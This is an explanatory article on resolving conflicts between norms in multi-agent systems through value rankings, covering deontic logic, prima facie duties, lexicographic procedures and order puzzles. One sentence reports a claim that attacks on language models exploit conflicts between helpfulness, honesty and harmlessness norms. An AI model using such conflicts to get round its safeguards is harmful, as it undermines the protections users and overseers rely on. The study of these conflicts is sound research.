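# How value priorities resolve conflicts between obligations in normative multi-agent systems

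## What are norms, values and obligations in a multi-agent system, and when do obligations conflict?

A normative multi-agent system is a group of software agents that share an environment and act under norms, which are rules about what each agent must, may or must not do. The agents often act for people or organisations, and they can break the norms. Research on these systems draws on law, the social sciences and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright put into its modern form in 1951. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) describes applications that include data licensing, wireless grids, autonomous vehicles and virtual worlds. Conflicts between norms are a recurring problem in all of them. For example, an agent may have to be punctual and also have to leave a conversation undisturbed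 when it cannot do both. Some approaches identify the value each norm serves, such as timeliness or civility, and use the priority among those values to decide what the agent must do.

### Agents, norms and values

An agent perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, a definition that Santos, Zahn and colleagues take from a standard textbook in their survey *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*. The agent chooses its own actions. In an open system, different people design the agents independently and each agent pursues its own interests, so nobody can program the whole group to cooperate. Norms influence what the agents do but leave the choice to them.

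In most formal accounts, a norm has a type (obligation, prohibition or permission), an addressee (an agent, a role or an organisation) and an action or state that it regulates. Many norms also have conditions that determine when they apply, and some attach a sanction to violation or a reward to compliance. In a stock exchange example from Santos and colleagues, the intermediary in a sale of shares has an obligation to agree to the terms of the contract, which applies only in the USA, between noon and midnight on one particular day.

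A value is something worth promoting, such as timeliness, civility, privacy or safety. An action promotes a value if it leaves that value better served and demotes it if it leaves it worse served. For Andrighetto and colleagues, values connect an agent's private and social sides. They belong to a society's culture, and they are also the standards by which an individual judges how much its other attitudes matter. Two values can favor different actions, as when someone outside a burning house could go in to save a victim or stay out to save their own life.

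The same volume contains the idea behind value-based conflict resolution in a single parenthesis within a list of requirements for legal rule languages. If norm r1 promotes value v1, norm r2 promotes value v2, and v1 is preferable to v2, then r1 overrides r2. The parenthesis does not define "preferable" or specify what follows when an action serves each value a little.

### Why the norms are breakable

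A designer could try to make violations impossible, as when a railway fences off the platform and installs a door that opens only with a valid ticket. Andrighetto and colleagues see two limits to this approach. First, a fence can enforce a prohibition, but an obligation requires a positive act, and no arrangement of the surroundings can make an autonomous agent perform one. The designer can only attach consequences to doing it or not doing it. Second, a determined passenger can still break through the barrier.

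They also have reasons of principle. A specification that excludes illegal behaviour cannot state what should happen when such behaviour occurs anyway. It also leaves no room for norms, since philosophers and logicians mostly agree that a genuine norm can be violated. A ban on being both inside and outside a room at once would not qualify, because nobody could break it. Such a specification also omits the agent's decision whether to comply, which is part of what makes the agent autonomous. They therefore treat norms as soft constraints, whose violations a system detects and sanctions after the fact. For example, a passenger can board a train without a ticket and risk meeting an inspector.

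Conflict is another reason to treat norms as breakable rather than as hard constraints. When two hard constraints conflict, the agent has no admissible action left, but if it can break either norm, it still has a choice, and one can ask which choice is right.

### From a norm to an obligation

A norm is a standing rule, and an obligation is what that rule requires of a particular agent in a particular situation. Pigozzi and van der Torre, in the *Journal of Applied Logics* (2017), write a conditional norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that if a is the case, x ought to be the case. To find the obligations in a situation, one picks out the norms whose conditions the facts satisfy and collects the x from each. Logicians call this step detachment.

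Detachment can be chained, so that one detached obligation triggers another. One example comes from instructions to authors: if the text area is 25 by 15 centimetres, the main text must be in 12-point type, and if the main text is in 12-point type, the references must be in 10-point type. An author who uses the prescribed text area has both obligations. Chaining is riskier with more than one agent. Suppose John must pay Peter $1,000 if he owes it, and Peter must write a receipt if John pays. The debt alone should not oblige Peter to write a receipt, because John may never pay.

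In this invented example, two norms detach at the same time. An assistant agent must deliver a document to a meeting that is about to start, but two people are talking in the doorway and blocking it. Norm T, which serves timeliness, requires an agent that has a document for a meeting to be there at the start. Norm C, which serves civility, requires an agent that comes upon a conversation not to interrupt it. Both conditions hold, so the agent is obliged to be on time and also obliged not to interrupt. It has three actions to choose from.

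| Action | Arrival | Effect on the conversation | Norm T | Norm C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | On time | Interruption | Complies | Breaks |
| Wait | Five minutes late | None | Breaks | Complies |
| Briefly excuse itself | One minute late | Short interruption | Breaks | Breaks |

To the letter, the third action breaks both norms.

### Why standard deontic logic cannot hold the conflict

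Standard deontic logic is a modal logic, built on the pattern of the logic of necessity. Its operator O reads "it is obligatory that". An act A is forbidden when O(¬A) holds and permitted when O(¬A) does not hold. To ordinary propositional logic the system adds a rule that every theorem is obligatory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes as mostly a technical convenience, and two axioms:

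K: O(A → B) → (O(A) → O(B))

D: O(A) → ¬O(¬A)

The usual interpretation uses possible worlds. O(A) is true if A holds in every ideal alternative to the world as it is, and there is always at least one such alternative. Axiom D follows directly, because no world contains both A and its negation. Now suppose that one norm yields an obligation to do A and another yields an obligation not to do it:

1. O(A), from the first norm
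2. O(¬A), from the second norm
3. ¬O(¬A), from line 1 by axiom D

Line 3 contradicts line 2, so any description of an agent under both obligations is inconsistent in this logic.

The doorway case does not quite have this form, because "be there at the start" and "interrupt" are different acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives a second principle that connects them: if A is obligatory and doing A unavoidably brings about B, then B is obligatory too. In the doorway, being on time unavoidably brings about an interruption, so norm T yields an obligation to interrupt. Norm C yields an obligation not to interrupt, so the three lines apply.

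The conflict leads to a contradiction even without this principle, which is commonly rejected because it is odd to turn a duty of punctuality into a duty to interrupt people. The same entry gives another derivation, which assumes that an agent that ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both, and that an agent can do whatever it ought to do. It follows that the assistant ought to arrive on time without interrupting, and therefore that it can, which contradicts the fact that it cannot.

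Giving up axiom D is not enough either. Nair, in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, starts from two inferences that look harmless. If drivers ought to keep below fifty miles an hour, they ought to keep below a hundred. If a citizen ought either to fight in the army or to do public service, and ought not to fight, then the citizen ought to do public service. Now suppose that O(A) and O(¬A) both hold. By the first pattern, O(A) gives O(A or B) for any B. By the second, O(A or B) and O(¬A) give O(B). The agent in the doorway would then be obliged to shred the document, and to do anything else substituted for B. Logicians call this deontic explosion, and according to Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), a logic tolerates conflicts only if it blocks this explosion.

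Nair also proves that no logic can block the explosion and keep both harmless inferences if it has two ordinary structural features: extra premises never cancel a conclusion, and a conclusion, once drawn, can serve as a premise for the next. Reasoning about conflicts therefore has to relax at least one of these features. Default logics relax the first by letting new information cancel an earlier conclusion, and much of the work on norm conflicts takes the same approach.

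The norms T and C are still consistent with each other. Norms are neither true nor false, so they cannot contradict each other as statements do. The encyclopedia's entry on dilemmas reports a better test from the philosopher Ruth Marcus: a set of rules is consistent if agents could obey all of them in some possible world. T and C pass this test because agents could obey both if the doorway were empty. The contradiction arises only between the obligations that T and C produce on this occasion.

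### Direct, indirect and intersecting conflicts

A norm conflict is a situation in which no available action complies with every applicable norm. This definition excludes cases where one norm permits an act and another forbids it, though people often call these conflicts too. As Santos and colleagues explain, the agent can comply with both norms by not performing the act.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) classifies conflicts between norms by how the behaviours they regulate overlap. In a direct conflict, both norms concern the same behaviour. For example, "you must help cook on Monday" and a later instruction, "you cannot help cook in the morning", conflict on Monday morning. In an indirect conflict, one behaviour is a special case of the other, as when a sister who said weeks ago that she wanted no help with the cooking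 now asks for help with the vegetables. In an intersecting conflict, the behaviours overlap but neither contains the other. For example, an instruction to help and an instruction not to cook conflict over helping to cook.

Overlapping norms do not always conflict. An agent who must help and must not cook can lay the table, and faces a norm conflict only if cooking is the only help that anyone needs. Olson and colleagues make a related point about obligations and optional acts. "You must cook on Monday" does not conflict with "helping cook in the morning is optional", because an obligation to cook is not an obligation to cook in every possible way.

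Being on time and interrupting people usually just intersect, since most ways of being on time disturb nobody. In the blocked doorway, the agent can be on time only by interrupting, so the conflict there is indirect. According to Santos and colleagues, software can detect a direct conflict by comparing the components of the norms, but needs knowledge of the domain to detect an indirect one. Some methods search for conflicts when the designers build the system and others while it runs. The second approach suits a conflict that depends on where two people are standing. The detection methods in their survey also examine norms only two at a time, so they would miss a conflict among three norms that the agent can satisfy in pairs but not all together.

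Conflicts of this circumstantial kind are common. Pigozzi and van der Torre give the example of the money-transfer network SWIFT. US anti-terror law required SWIFT to disclose customer information, while European law required it to keep that information confidential. Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that many attacks on language models work by creating conflicts between the norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. System designers often resolve a conflict by choosing the norm that has higher authority, is more recent or is more specific, and none of these criteria depends on what the norms are for.

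### Prima facie and all-things-considered obligations

An older way to keep axiom D is to deny that both requirements are obligations in the full sense. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, W. D. Ross introduced the term "prima facie duty" for a feature that an act has because of its kind, such as keeping a promise. Such an act would be a duty proper if no other morally significant feature of the situation counted against it. A prima facie obligation is therefore a requirement that holds unless a stronger consideration overrides it. An all-things-considered obligation is what the agent must do after taking every applicable norm and its priority into account.

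The encyclopedia's entry on deontic logic illustrates the difference between prima facie and all-things-considered obligations with a person who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and whose child starts to choke. Both requirements are real, but taking the child to the hospital overrides the lunch. On this reading, standard deontic logic describes only all-things-considered obligations, so the example doesn't violate axiom D, because keeping the lunch date is no longer such an obligation. However, the logic doesn't provide a way to get from the prima facie obligations to the final one.

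Sometimes neither of two conflicting requirements overrides the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term "genuine dilemma" for these cases. Its hardest example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. The same moral principle supports both requirements, so it cannot be used to rank one above the other. Philosophers who deny that genuine dilemmas exist reply that her all-things-considered obligation is to save either one child or the other.

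Ross offered no procedure for weighing conflicting duties. In his view, one studies the situation as fully as one can and forms a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing, and it is never more than an opinion. A program needs a computable procedure, and Pigozzi and van der Torre describe one. It forms every largest subset of the norms whose requirements are jointly compatible with the facts. Whatever at least one of these subsets requires is a prima facie obligation, and whatever all of them require is an all-things-considered obligation.

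In the doorway there are two such subsets, one containing only T and the other only C. The agent therefore has a prima facie obligation to be on time and another not to interrupt. The only obligation that follows from both subsets is the disjunction, to be on time or not to interrupt. Pushing through and waiting both satisfy it, so the construction does not determine which the agent should do. It does exclude the brief excuse, which makes the agent late and also interrupts, and it would exclude an hour's delay followed by a loud argument for the same reason.

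That is a strange result for an action that takes one minute and a few words. It arises because the construction records only whether the agent keeps or breaks each norm. The values behind the norms carry more information. An arrival can be more or less late, an interruption can be more or less rude, and the people the agent serves may care more about timeliness than civility, or the reverse. Given those values and some priority between them, which of the three actions must the agent take?

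## How does a ranking of values turn conflicting norms into one required action?

Designers often settle a conflict between norms by following the one that comes from a higher authority, is more recent or is more specific. Lawyers call these rules lex superior, lex posterior and lex specialis. A value ordering is worth adding only if it settles cases that these rules leave open, and the blocked doorway example is a fair test of whether it does.

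### Authority, recency and specificity

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, formalised the authority and recency rules for software that manages norms. In their example, the commander of a rescue operation must evacuate stranded aid workers and must not share the intelligence that the team's drones collect. Bad weather then grounds the team's helicopters, and the remaining plan relies on a partner force that needs the intelligence.

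The software resolves a conflict by narrowing one of the norms until the two no longer overlap. Suppose one norm obliges an agent to deploy a sensor at grid positions with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 5 to 45, and another forbids deploying it where X runs from 5 to 60 and Y from 15 to 40. If the obligation prevails, the prohibition keeps only two strips, one with X below 10 and one with X above 50. The software also keeps a history, so if someone later removes the obligation, the prohibition regains its full scope. Narrowing can take a lot of computation, because a new norm that conflicts with n existing ones, each with c constraints, can break up into as many as cⁿ pieces.

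Designers choose which norm gives way by writing policies, each of which specifies two norms and a condition. A policy can express lex posterior, the principle that a newer norm overrides an older one, with the condition that one norm is older than the other. If no policy covers a pair of conflicting norms, the new norm gives way to the existing one, which is the reverse of lex posterior. An earlier version of the system always narrowed the prohibition, to leave agents as many options as possible.

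Specificity matters less than it appears to. In presenting their 2024 calculus, Olson and colleagues call lex specialis, the principle that the more specific norm prevails, a red herring because the narrower norm often doesn't really conflict with the broader one. For example, someone who must cook on Monday but cannot cook vegetables in the morning can cook something else. When two instructions do contradict each other, the result depends on which came later. If someone says "you cannot cook vegetables" and later "you must help cook vegetables", the second instruction makes an exception for helping. In the opposite order, the later prohibition cancels the obligation, even though the obligation is more specific.

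*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) applies a related calculus in SocialBot, a dialogue agent that checks whether an act is permissible before carrying out a plan. When a prohibition overlaps with an obligation or permission and neither contains the other, the prohibition prevails regardless of which came first. For instance, a user named Plato, who likes juice and soda, forbids the bot to share his drink preferences with Socrates and then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the bot declines to answer. SocialBot responded correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which cover every combination of conflict type, preference and query that the experiment allowed. The dialogues are synthetic and the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so the result shows that the program follows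 its rules, but it is weaker evidence that the rules capture what real users mean.

If T and C come from the same person on the same day, neither norm has more authority or is more recent, and neither is a special case of the other. The 2024 calculus's proofs about recency assume that one norm is strictly later. When the dates are equal, each norm can cancel the other in that calculus if the program includes the fact that being punctual here means interrupting.

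The 2026 calculus does give a verdict if the designer writes C as a prohibition on interrupting. The scopes of the punctuality obligation and the prohibition only overlap, so the prohibition prevails and pushing through is impermissible. The verdict would be the same if the document were an evacuation order, but it depends on how the designer describes the doorway. If the program includes the fact that being on time entails interrupting here, the prohibition's scope contains the obligation's, and only a later prohibition could defeat the obligation. The two norms have the same date, so pushing through becomes permissible. It never becomes required, because norms in this system serve only as guard rails, and an obligation permits an act without giving the agent any intention to perform it.

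Some designers prefer to remove conflicts before the agent starts work. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) presents a way to decide which norms to keep, modify or remove, so that the agent doesn't need to reason about norms while it is running. This approach suits T and C poorly, because deleting either would sacrifice punctuality or manners even on days when the doorway is clear.

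### The ranking procedure

A value ordering gives the agent a reason to prefer T or C that depends on what each norm is for. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the norms in force. In the doorway these are T and C.
2. Map each norm to the value it serves. T serves timeliness and C serves civility.
3. Carry the value ordering over to the norms. If timeliness ranks above civility, T ranks above C.
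4. Compare the available actions lexicographically. Start with the highest norm and discard every action that breaks it, unless all of them do. Then take the survivors to the next norm, and continue down the list.
5. Read off the obligation. The agent must do whatever all the surviving actions have in common.

Step 3 is the rule that Andrighetto and colleagues put in a parenthesis. The other steps supply what it leaves out.

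Let n₁, n₂, …, nₖ be the norms in force from highest to lowest, and let cᵢ(a) be 1 if action a complies with nᵢ and 0 if it does not. Action a is better than action b if cᵢ(a) > cᵢ(b) at the first i where the two differ. O(x) holds if every best action makes x true. If the set of available actions is finite and nonempty, at least one action is best. No action makes both x and ¬x true, so O(x) and O(¬x) cannot both hold. The resulting obligations therefore satisfy axiom D of standard deontic logic, even though the original norms conflict.

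The doorway gives the following scores, with the higher norm written first:

| Action | Timeliness first: (T, C) | Civility first: (C, T) |
|---|---|---|
| Push through | (1, 0), required | (0, 1) |
| Wait | (0, 1) | (1, 0), required |
| Briefly excuse itself | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The agent must push through if timeliness comes first and wait if civility does. In both cases the higher norm permits only one action, so the lower norm does not affect the result. The lower norm matters when the higher one permits more than one action. For example, if the room had a second, unobstructed door, using it would score (1, 1) and be required under both orderings.

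The lower-ranked norm also determines the required action when every action violates the higher-ranked one. Suppose timeliness ranks first but the meeting has already begun. The agent is late whatever it does, so T rules out no actions, and C requires the agent to wait. That seems wrong for an agent whose designers put timeliness first, since each further minute makes the delay worse. The problem arises because compliance is scored as yes or no. Scoring it by minutes late would require the agent to go straight through.

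Counting minutes would not make the brief excuse the best option under either ranking, however, because arriving on time beats arriving one minute late when timeliness comes first, and no interruption beats a short one when civility does. In a lexicographic choice, even a large gain on the lower value cannot make up for a small loss on the higher one, so a compromise can win only if it ties for best on the higher value.

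*Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark for the values of AI agents, uses a shorter version of the same procedure. One of its priority orders ranks human wellbeing above procedural obedience and puts fairness last. An agent following the instructions chooses the action that satisfies the highest-priority value involved in the conflict, so it should refuse an authorised step that would materially harm someone.

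Other systems rank the resulting states and leave the norms implicit. In a simulated search-and-rescue task in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), a "deontic" agent compares the state its next action would produce with the states it could reach by other feasible actions. If one of those is normatively preferable, the agent switches to the action that leads to it. The agent prefers states that avoid hazard zones to otherwise equivalent states that enter them. This preference does not settle the choice between a safe route that misses a victim and a hazardous route that reaches one, because the two are not otherwise equivalent. The designer would still have to specify whether safety or rescue comes first.

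Step 2 can also be difficult because the value at stake may depend on the facts. *Towards a computational model of social norms* (2018) comes close to the doorway example by measuring time and politeness separately, along with wealth and dignity, for a seller and a client on the Spanish Steps. Once the client knows that the seller is cheating, being rude to the seller no longer lowers the client's politeness score. By the same reasoning, a norm against interrupting may serve civility when two colleagues are talking but serve little purpose when they are blocking the door deliberately.

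### What becomes of the losing norm

If timeliness comes first and the agent pushes through, it has still interrupted two people, and they may expect an apology. Logicians call a duty of this kind a contrary-to-duty obligation: it tells an agent what it must do once it has broken another norm. Such duties cause trouble in standard deontic logic. The best-known example, from James Forrester, has two norms: do not kill, and if you kill, do it gently. Let k stand for killing and g for killing gently, and suppose that someone does kill:

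1. O(¬k), the ban on killing
2. k → O(g), the norm for those who kill
3. k, the fact
4. O(g), from lines 2 and 3
5. O(k), from line 4, because killing gently is a way of killing

Line 5 contradicts line 1 by axiom D. The usual remedy is to make obligations conditional and interpret them through a ranking of possible worlds. O(B/A), read "B ought to be the case if A is", is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. The best worlds contain no killing, and the best of the worlds with killing are those where it is gentle, so both norms are true.

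The ranking procedure handles these duties in much the same way. Suppose that, in the doorway example, an agent that interrupts must also apologise afterwards, which serves civility, and an agent that is late must notify the people waiting, which serves timeliness. Each value now has two norms, and the agent can count how many it breaks. If timeliness comes first, the agent must push through, because that is the only way to break no timeliness norm. It must also apologise, because pushing through breaks one civility norm with an apology and two without. If civility comes first, it must wait and notify the meeting. The ranking still applies after the agent has done the wrong thing. If civility comes first and the agent has pushed through anyway, its best remaining action is to apologise.

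This works only if the losing norm stays in force. In some logics for exceptions, an obligation disappears exactly when someone violates it, which researchers call drowning. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) explains why this is a problem for checking compliance. If the rules for a holiday cottage forbid a fence, and the prohibition vanishes once a fence exists, an inspector has no violation to report.

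Still, some norms do give way without leaving anything to apologise for. In an example that Parent takes from the philosopher John Horty, etiquette forbids eating with one's fingers but requires it for asparagus. A guest who picks up the asparagus has done nothing wrong. Parent defines this sort of overriding by three conditions:

- Given the fixed facts, nobody can satisfy both obligations.
- The overriding obligation applies in a more specific situation.
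- An agent could be in that situation without already having broken the overridden obligation.

The last condition excludes gentle murder, since nobody can kill without breaking the ban on killing. When Parent ranks worlds from better to worse, an overridden obligation does not count as broken if the person complies with the one that overrides it. A world where a guest eats asparagus with their fingers is therefore as good as one where there is no asparagus and nobody eats with their fingers.

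T and C do not fit this definition because neither applies in a more specific situation than the other. A designer should not stretch the definition to cover them. If an outranked norm did not count as broken, the agent's record would not show the interruption, and there would be no grounds for any apology or sanction that depends on a breach. The value ordering should determine which norm the agent acts on, and the record should still show the other as broken.

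Parent also discusses a side effect of the older semantics that separates the two cases. If no guest uses their fingers in the best worlds, but guests do use them in the best worlds with asparagus, then the best worlds contain no asparagus. This leads to the absurd conclusion that nobody ought to be served asparagus. Parent avoids it by ranking worlds separately by how good and how normal they are. The parallel conclusion about the doorway, that nobody ought to be blocking it, is sensible. A guest loses nothing by meeting an exception to a rule of etiquette, but when two values conflict, one of them is fulfilled less than it could have been.

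### Priorities in default logic and the order puzzle

Horty's own theory of conflicting obligations uses default rules, which support a conclusion unless something defeats it. In the 2007 version, a default theory consists of a set of facts, a set of default rules and a ranking of the rules that stays fixed during the reasoning. An agent looks for a stable set of rules to act on. A set is stable if it contains exactly the rules that pass three tests, given the facts and the set's own conclusions. The rule's premise must hold, its conclusion must not contradict the set's conclusions, and no higher-ranked rule whose premise holds may contradict that conclusion.

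In the doorway example, T becomes a rule from "there is a document to deliver" to "be on time", and C becomes a rule from "there is a conversation" to "do not interrupt". The facts include that being on time means interrupting. If T ranks higher, the set containing only C is unstable, because T's premise holds and its conclusion contradicts C's. The set containing only T is stable, so the agent must be on time. If C ranks higher, the agent must not interrupt. With no ranking, both sets are stable, so the conflict between the two prima facie obligations remains unresolved.

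The calculus in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) lets a designer build the priority into the norms themselves. Each norm carries a list of what must and must not follow from the facts for it to apply. One example in the paper is the norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes of Jewish prayer, unless it is night. A designer who puts civility first could likewise write T as "be on time, unless a conversation is in the way". This makes each norm's exceptions easy to inspect. However, if the user later decides that timeliness matters more, the designer must find and rewrite every exception that reflected the old priority, whereas in Horty's theory changing the ranking would be enough.

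Without such exceptions, the calculus would again yield both obligations, T and C, in the doorway, because Piazza and Sabatini let an agent accept any obligation that belongs to at least one consistent set. They think a more sceptical policy would exclude too many viable obligations.

The doorway is an easy case in one respect: the conditions of both norms hold from the start. When complying with one norm brings another into force, even a complete ranking can leave the answer in dispute. Jörg Hansen made this "order puzzle" central to a 2008 paper on prioritised conditional imperatives. In his example, you are going to a party and have received three requests, listed here from most to least important:

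- Your mother: if you drink, don't drive.
- Your best friend: if you go to the party, do the driving.
- An acquaintance: if you go to the party, have a drink with me.

You cannot satisfy all of them. Three reasonable ways of applying the same ranking lead to three different evenings:

| Method | Drive? | Drink? | Whose request you break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly follow the highest request that now applies | Yes | Yes | Your mother's |
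| Horty's fixed priorities | No | Yes | Your friend's |
| Hansen's proposal | Yes | No | The acquaintance's |

Following the highest-ranked applicable request goes wrong because your mother's request, the most important one, does not apply at first. You agree to drive and then to drink, and by the time her request applies, you have already committed yourself to breaking it. Few people would defend a method that produces this result.

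Horty's theory avoids this. Nothing ranked above the acquaintance's request contradicts it, so you drink. Your mother's request now applies and defeats your friend's, so you don't drive. No other set of requests is stable. For example, if you accept only your friend's request, you must add the acquaintance's because it passes all three tests, and then your mother's request defeats your friend's.

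Hansen's method selects requests that you can obey together. It considers them from highest to lowest priority and accepts each one that, given the facts, you can obey along with those already accepted. You can obey both your mother and your friend by driving and not drinking. You couldn't also obey the acquaintance's request, so you reject it.

Horty's answer is more attractive in his original version of the puzzle, in which three officers give a soldier orders about a heater and a window. A soldier should arguably carry out each order as given unless a superior's order prevents it, and no superior has forbidden what the lowest-ranking officer wants. When the priorities come from values, Hansen's answer seems better. Suppose that the requests serve safety, loyalty and conviviality, from most to least important. If you accept the drink, you let your friend down for the sake of the least important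 value, when you could have served the other two. The five-step procedure also gives Hansen's answer, because it compares complete courses of action, and driving sober is the only one that complies with the top two requests.

### Incomplete rankings and norms that serve several values

People often cannot rank every pair of values. A cautious way to use an incomplete ranking is to consider every complete ranking compatible with it and require only what all of them require. Suppose safety ranks above both timeliness and civility, but nobody has ranked timeliness against civility. Suppose also that the doorway example has a fourth action, in which the agent shoves its way in and knocks someone over. Both possible complete rankings exclude the shove and the brief excuse. One then selects pushing through and the other selects waiting, so the agent must do one of the two, but the partial ranking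 does not determine which.

Ranking values equally is different from not comparing them, though both can leave a conflict unresolved. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) sorts values into levels of importance and compares them quantitatively one level at a time, starting with the most important. One of its agents, Anna, treats her five tasks as equally important, so they share a single level and the ranking reduces to a comparison of amounts.

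Step 3 is harder when a norm serves several values. Suppose an office assistant has two norms. One forbids it to read a colleague's calendar, which serves privacy. The other requires it to warn colleagues when a meeting moves, which serves both timeliness and civility. The norms conflict when a meeting moves and the assistant cannot find out whom to warn without opening a calendar. Timeliness ranks highest, followed by privacy and then civility. If each norm takes the rank of its most important value, the duty to warn prevails, because timeliness ranks above privacy. If each takes the rank of its least important value, the ban on reading calendars prevails, because privacy ranks above civility. Even a complete ranking of the values does not determine which norm ranks higher, so the designer also has to choose how to rank norms by the values they serve. The same difficulty arises on a larger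 scale when ranking whole sets of norms.

An agent could instead skip the norms and compare actions directly by how well they serve each value. This often gives the same answer, but not always. Suppose everyone has already heard that the meeting has moved. The duty to warn is still in force, so an assistant that compares norms and gives this duty the rank of timeliness must still open the calendar. An assistant that compares actions would leave it closed, because opening it would reduce privacy somewhat and another warning would make nobody more punctual. Comparing actions by value follows the reasons behind the norms more closely, but it requires the agent to predict consequences, which it may do badly, and it gives other agents less to rely on than a known set of rules.

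A value ordering cannot resolve a conflict between norms that serve the same value. If the assistant must attend two meetings that start at the same time, both obligations serve timeliness. The assistant can then use the older rules and attend the meeting that the more senior person called, or follow the more recent instruction. A system can combine the two methods by applying the value ordering first and using authority or recency only for conflicts that the ordering leaves unresolved.

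All of these procedures assume that the agent knows what its actions will cause. The Miners' Puzzle is a case where it does not. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and water is rising. Rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten miners live if the rescuers block the right shaft, all ten die if they block the wrong one, and nine live if they block neither, because the water divides. Most people think the rescuers should block neither. Yet a lexicographic agent whose highest value was the chance of saving everyone would block one, because that gives a one-half chance of saving all ten and blocking neither gives no chance.

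*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) applies a new logic to the miners puzzle. In this logic, an action is obligatory if it has the highest expected deontic value among the agent's alternatives. That value depends on how desirable and how likely the action's outcomes are. Blocking one shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so if each life counts equally, the rescuers must leave both open. Reaching this result requires knowing how much better it is to save ten people than nine, which a ranking doesn't show.

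## What must the agent do when values are weighted, or weighted equally?

Value weights are numbers that specify how much each value counts, which a ranking leaves out. With weights, a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. Weights also let a designer declare two values equal, but "equal" can mean three different things, and the agent's obligation depends on which one the designer means.

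### Three meanings of "equal"

Suppose a designer decides that timeliness and civility matter equally. This could mean that someone has compared them and ranked them as tied. It could mean that nobody can compare them, in which case neither is more important, but they are not equally important either. Or it could mean that each has a numerical weight of one half, which fixes how much civility the agent should give up for a given gain in timeliness.

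A tie is easy to confuse with a failure of comparison, since in both cases nobody can name the better option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a test that separates them, the small improvement argument. In Joseph Raz's version, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It does not seem better, so the original careers are not exactly equal.

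The test also applies to the doorway example. Suppose that the agent can only push through or wait, and that the designer thinks neither is better. Now suppose that the agent would apologize as it pushed through, which makes that option a little better. If the designer concludes that the agent should now push through, the original options were tied. If the designer still can't choose, the options were not tied, and philosophers often call such options incommensurable. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that the word covers many loosely related ideas.

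Some philosophers reject the argument because they think the options are comparable and the chooser just doesn't know enough to compare them. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so there may be no fact about which option is better in a borderline case. The difference matters to a designer because the agent can ask its user more questions if the obstacle is ignorance, but questions won't help if no ranking exists.

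### What a tie requires

If norms T and C tie and the agent scores compliance as yes or no, pushing through and waiting are the best actions. There are two ways to derive an obligation from them. On the conflict reading, the agent has two obligations, one to push through and one to wait. On the disjunctive reading, its only obligation is to do one or the other.

Thomason, reviewing Horty's 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*, connects the two readings to default logic. When a default theory supports several sets of conclusions, an obligation holds under the conflict reading if at least one set supports it, and under the disjunctive reading only if all of them do. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), a design for a learning agent based on Horty's logic, adopts the disjunctive reading but uses "any" for it and "each" for the conflict reading, the reverse of Horty's usage. A programmer who followed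 that wording literally could build an agent with incompatible obligations.

The choice of reading affects how others judge the agent afterwards. On the conflict reading, wrongdoing is unavoidable, because whether the agent pushes through or waits, it fails to do something it ought, all things considered, to have done. On the disjunctive reading, the agent does everything it has to by taking either option. The record should show a broken norm on either reading.

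Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, defends the disjunctive reading. On this view, unresolvable conflicts are possible, but they are not dilemmas, because the agent is only obligated to satisfy one or the other of the prima facie obligations. Brink relies partly on the familiar paradox about having to do both things at once, but also derives other paradoxes from assumptions that are harder to give up. According to Thomason, Horty shows that the arguments against conflicting all-things-considered obligations fail, and that Brink's account misses the intended conclusions in certain cases. Thomason concludes that both readings are viable.

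The conflict reading requires a logic that treats the conflict as consistent and still blocks deontic explosion. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) takes these two requirements from the logician Lou Goble. The disjunctive reading avoids both because it never produces two conflicting obligations.

Neither reading gives the agent a specific action to take. Thomason points out that in practical reasoning generally, an intention has to be specific, and what several good plans have in common may not itself be a coherent plan. An agent can carry out "push through or wait" only by doing one of them, so it needs a tie-breaker.

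Some tie-breakers, such as authority, recency, or a person's verdict on an earlier case, supply a missing reason. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot crossing a narrow bridge. The robot has a reason to rescue someone drowning below and a reason not to knock a person off the bridge on the way. A "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, comments on what the robot did, and the robot can then add a priority between the two rules, so that the case is no longer a tie. A coin toss selects an action without supplying a reason, so the agent would have done nothing wrong by ignoring the coin, unless some further norm required it to follow the result.

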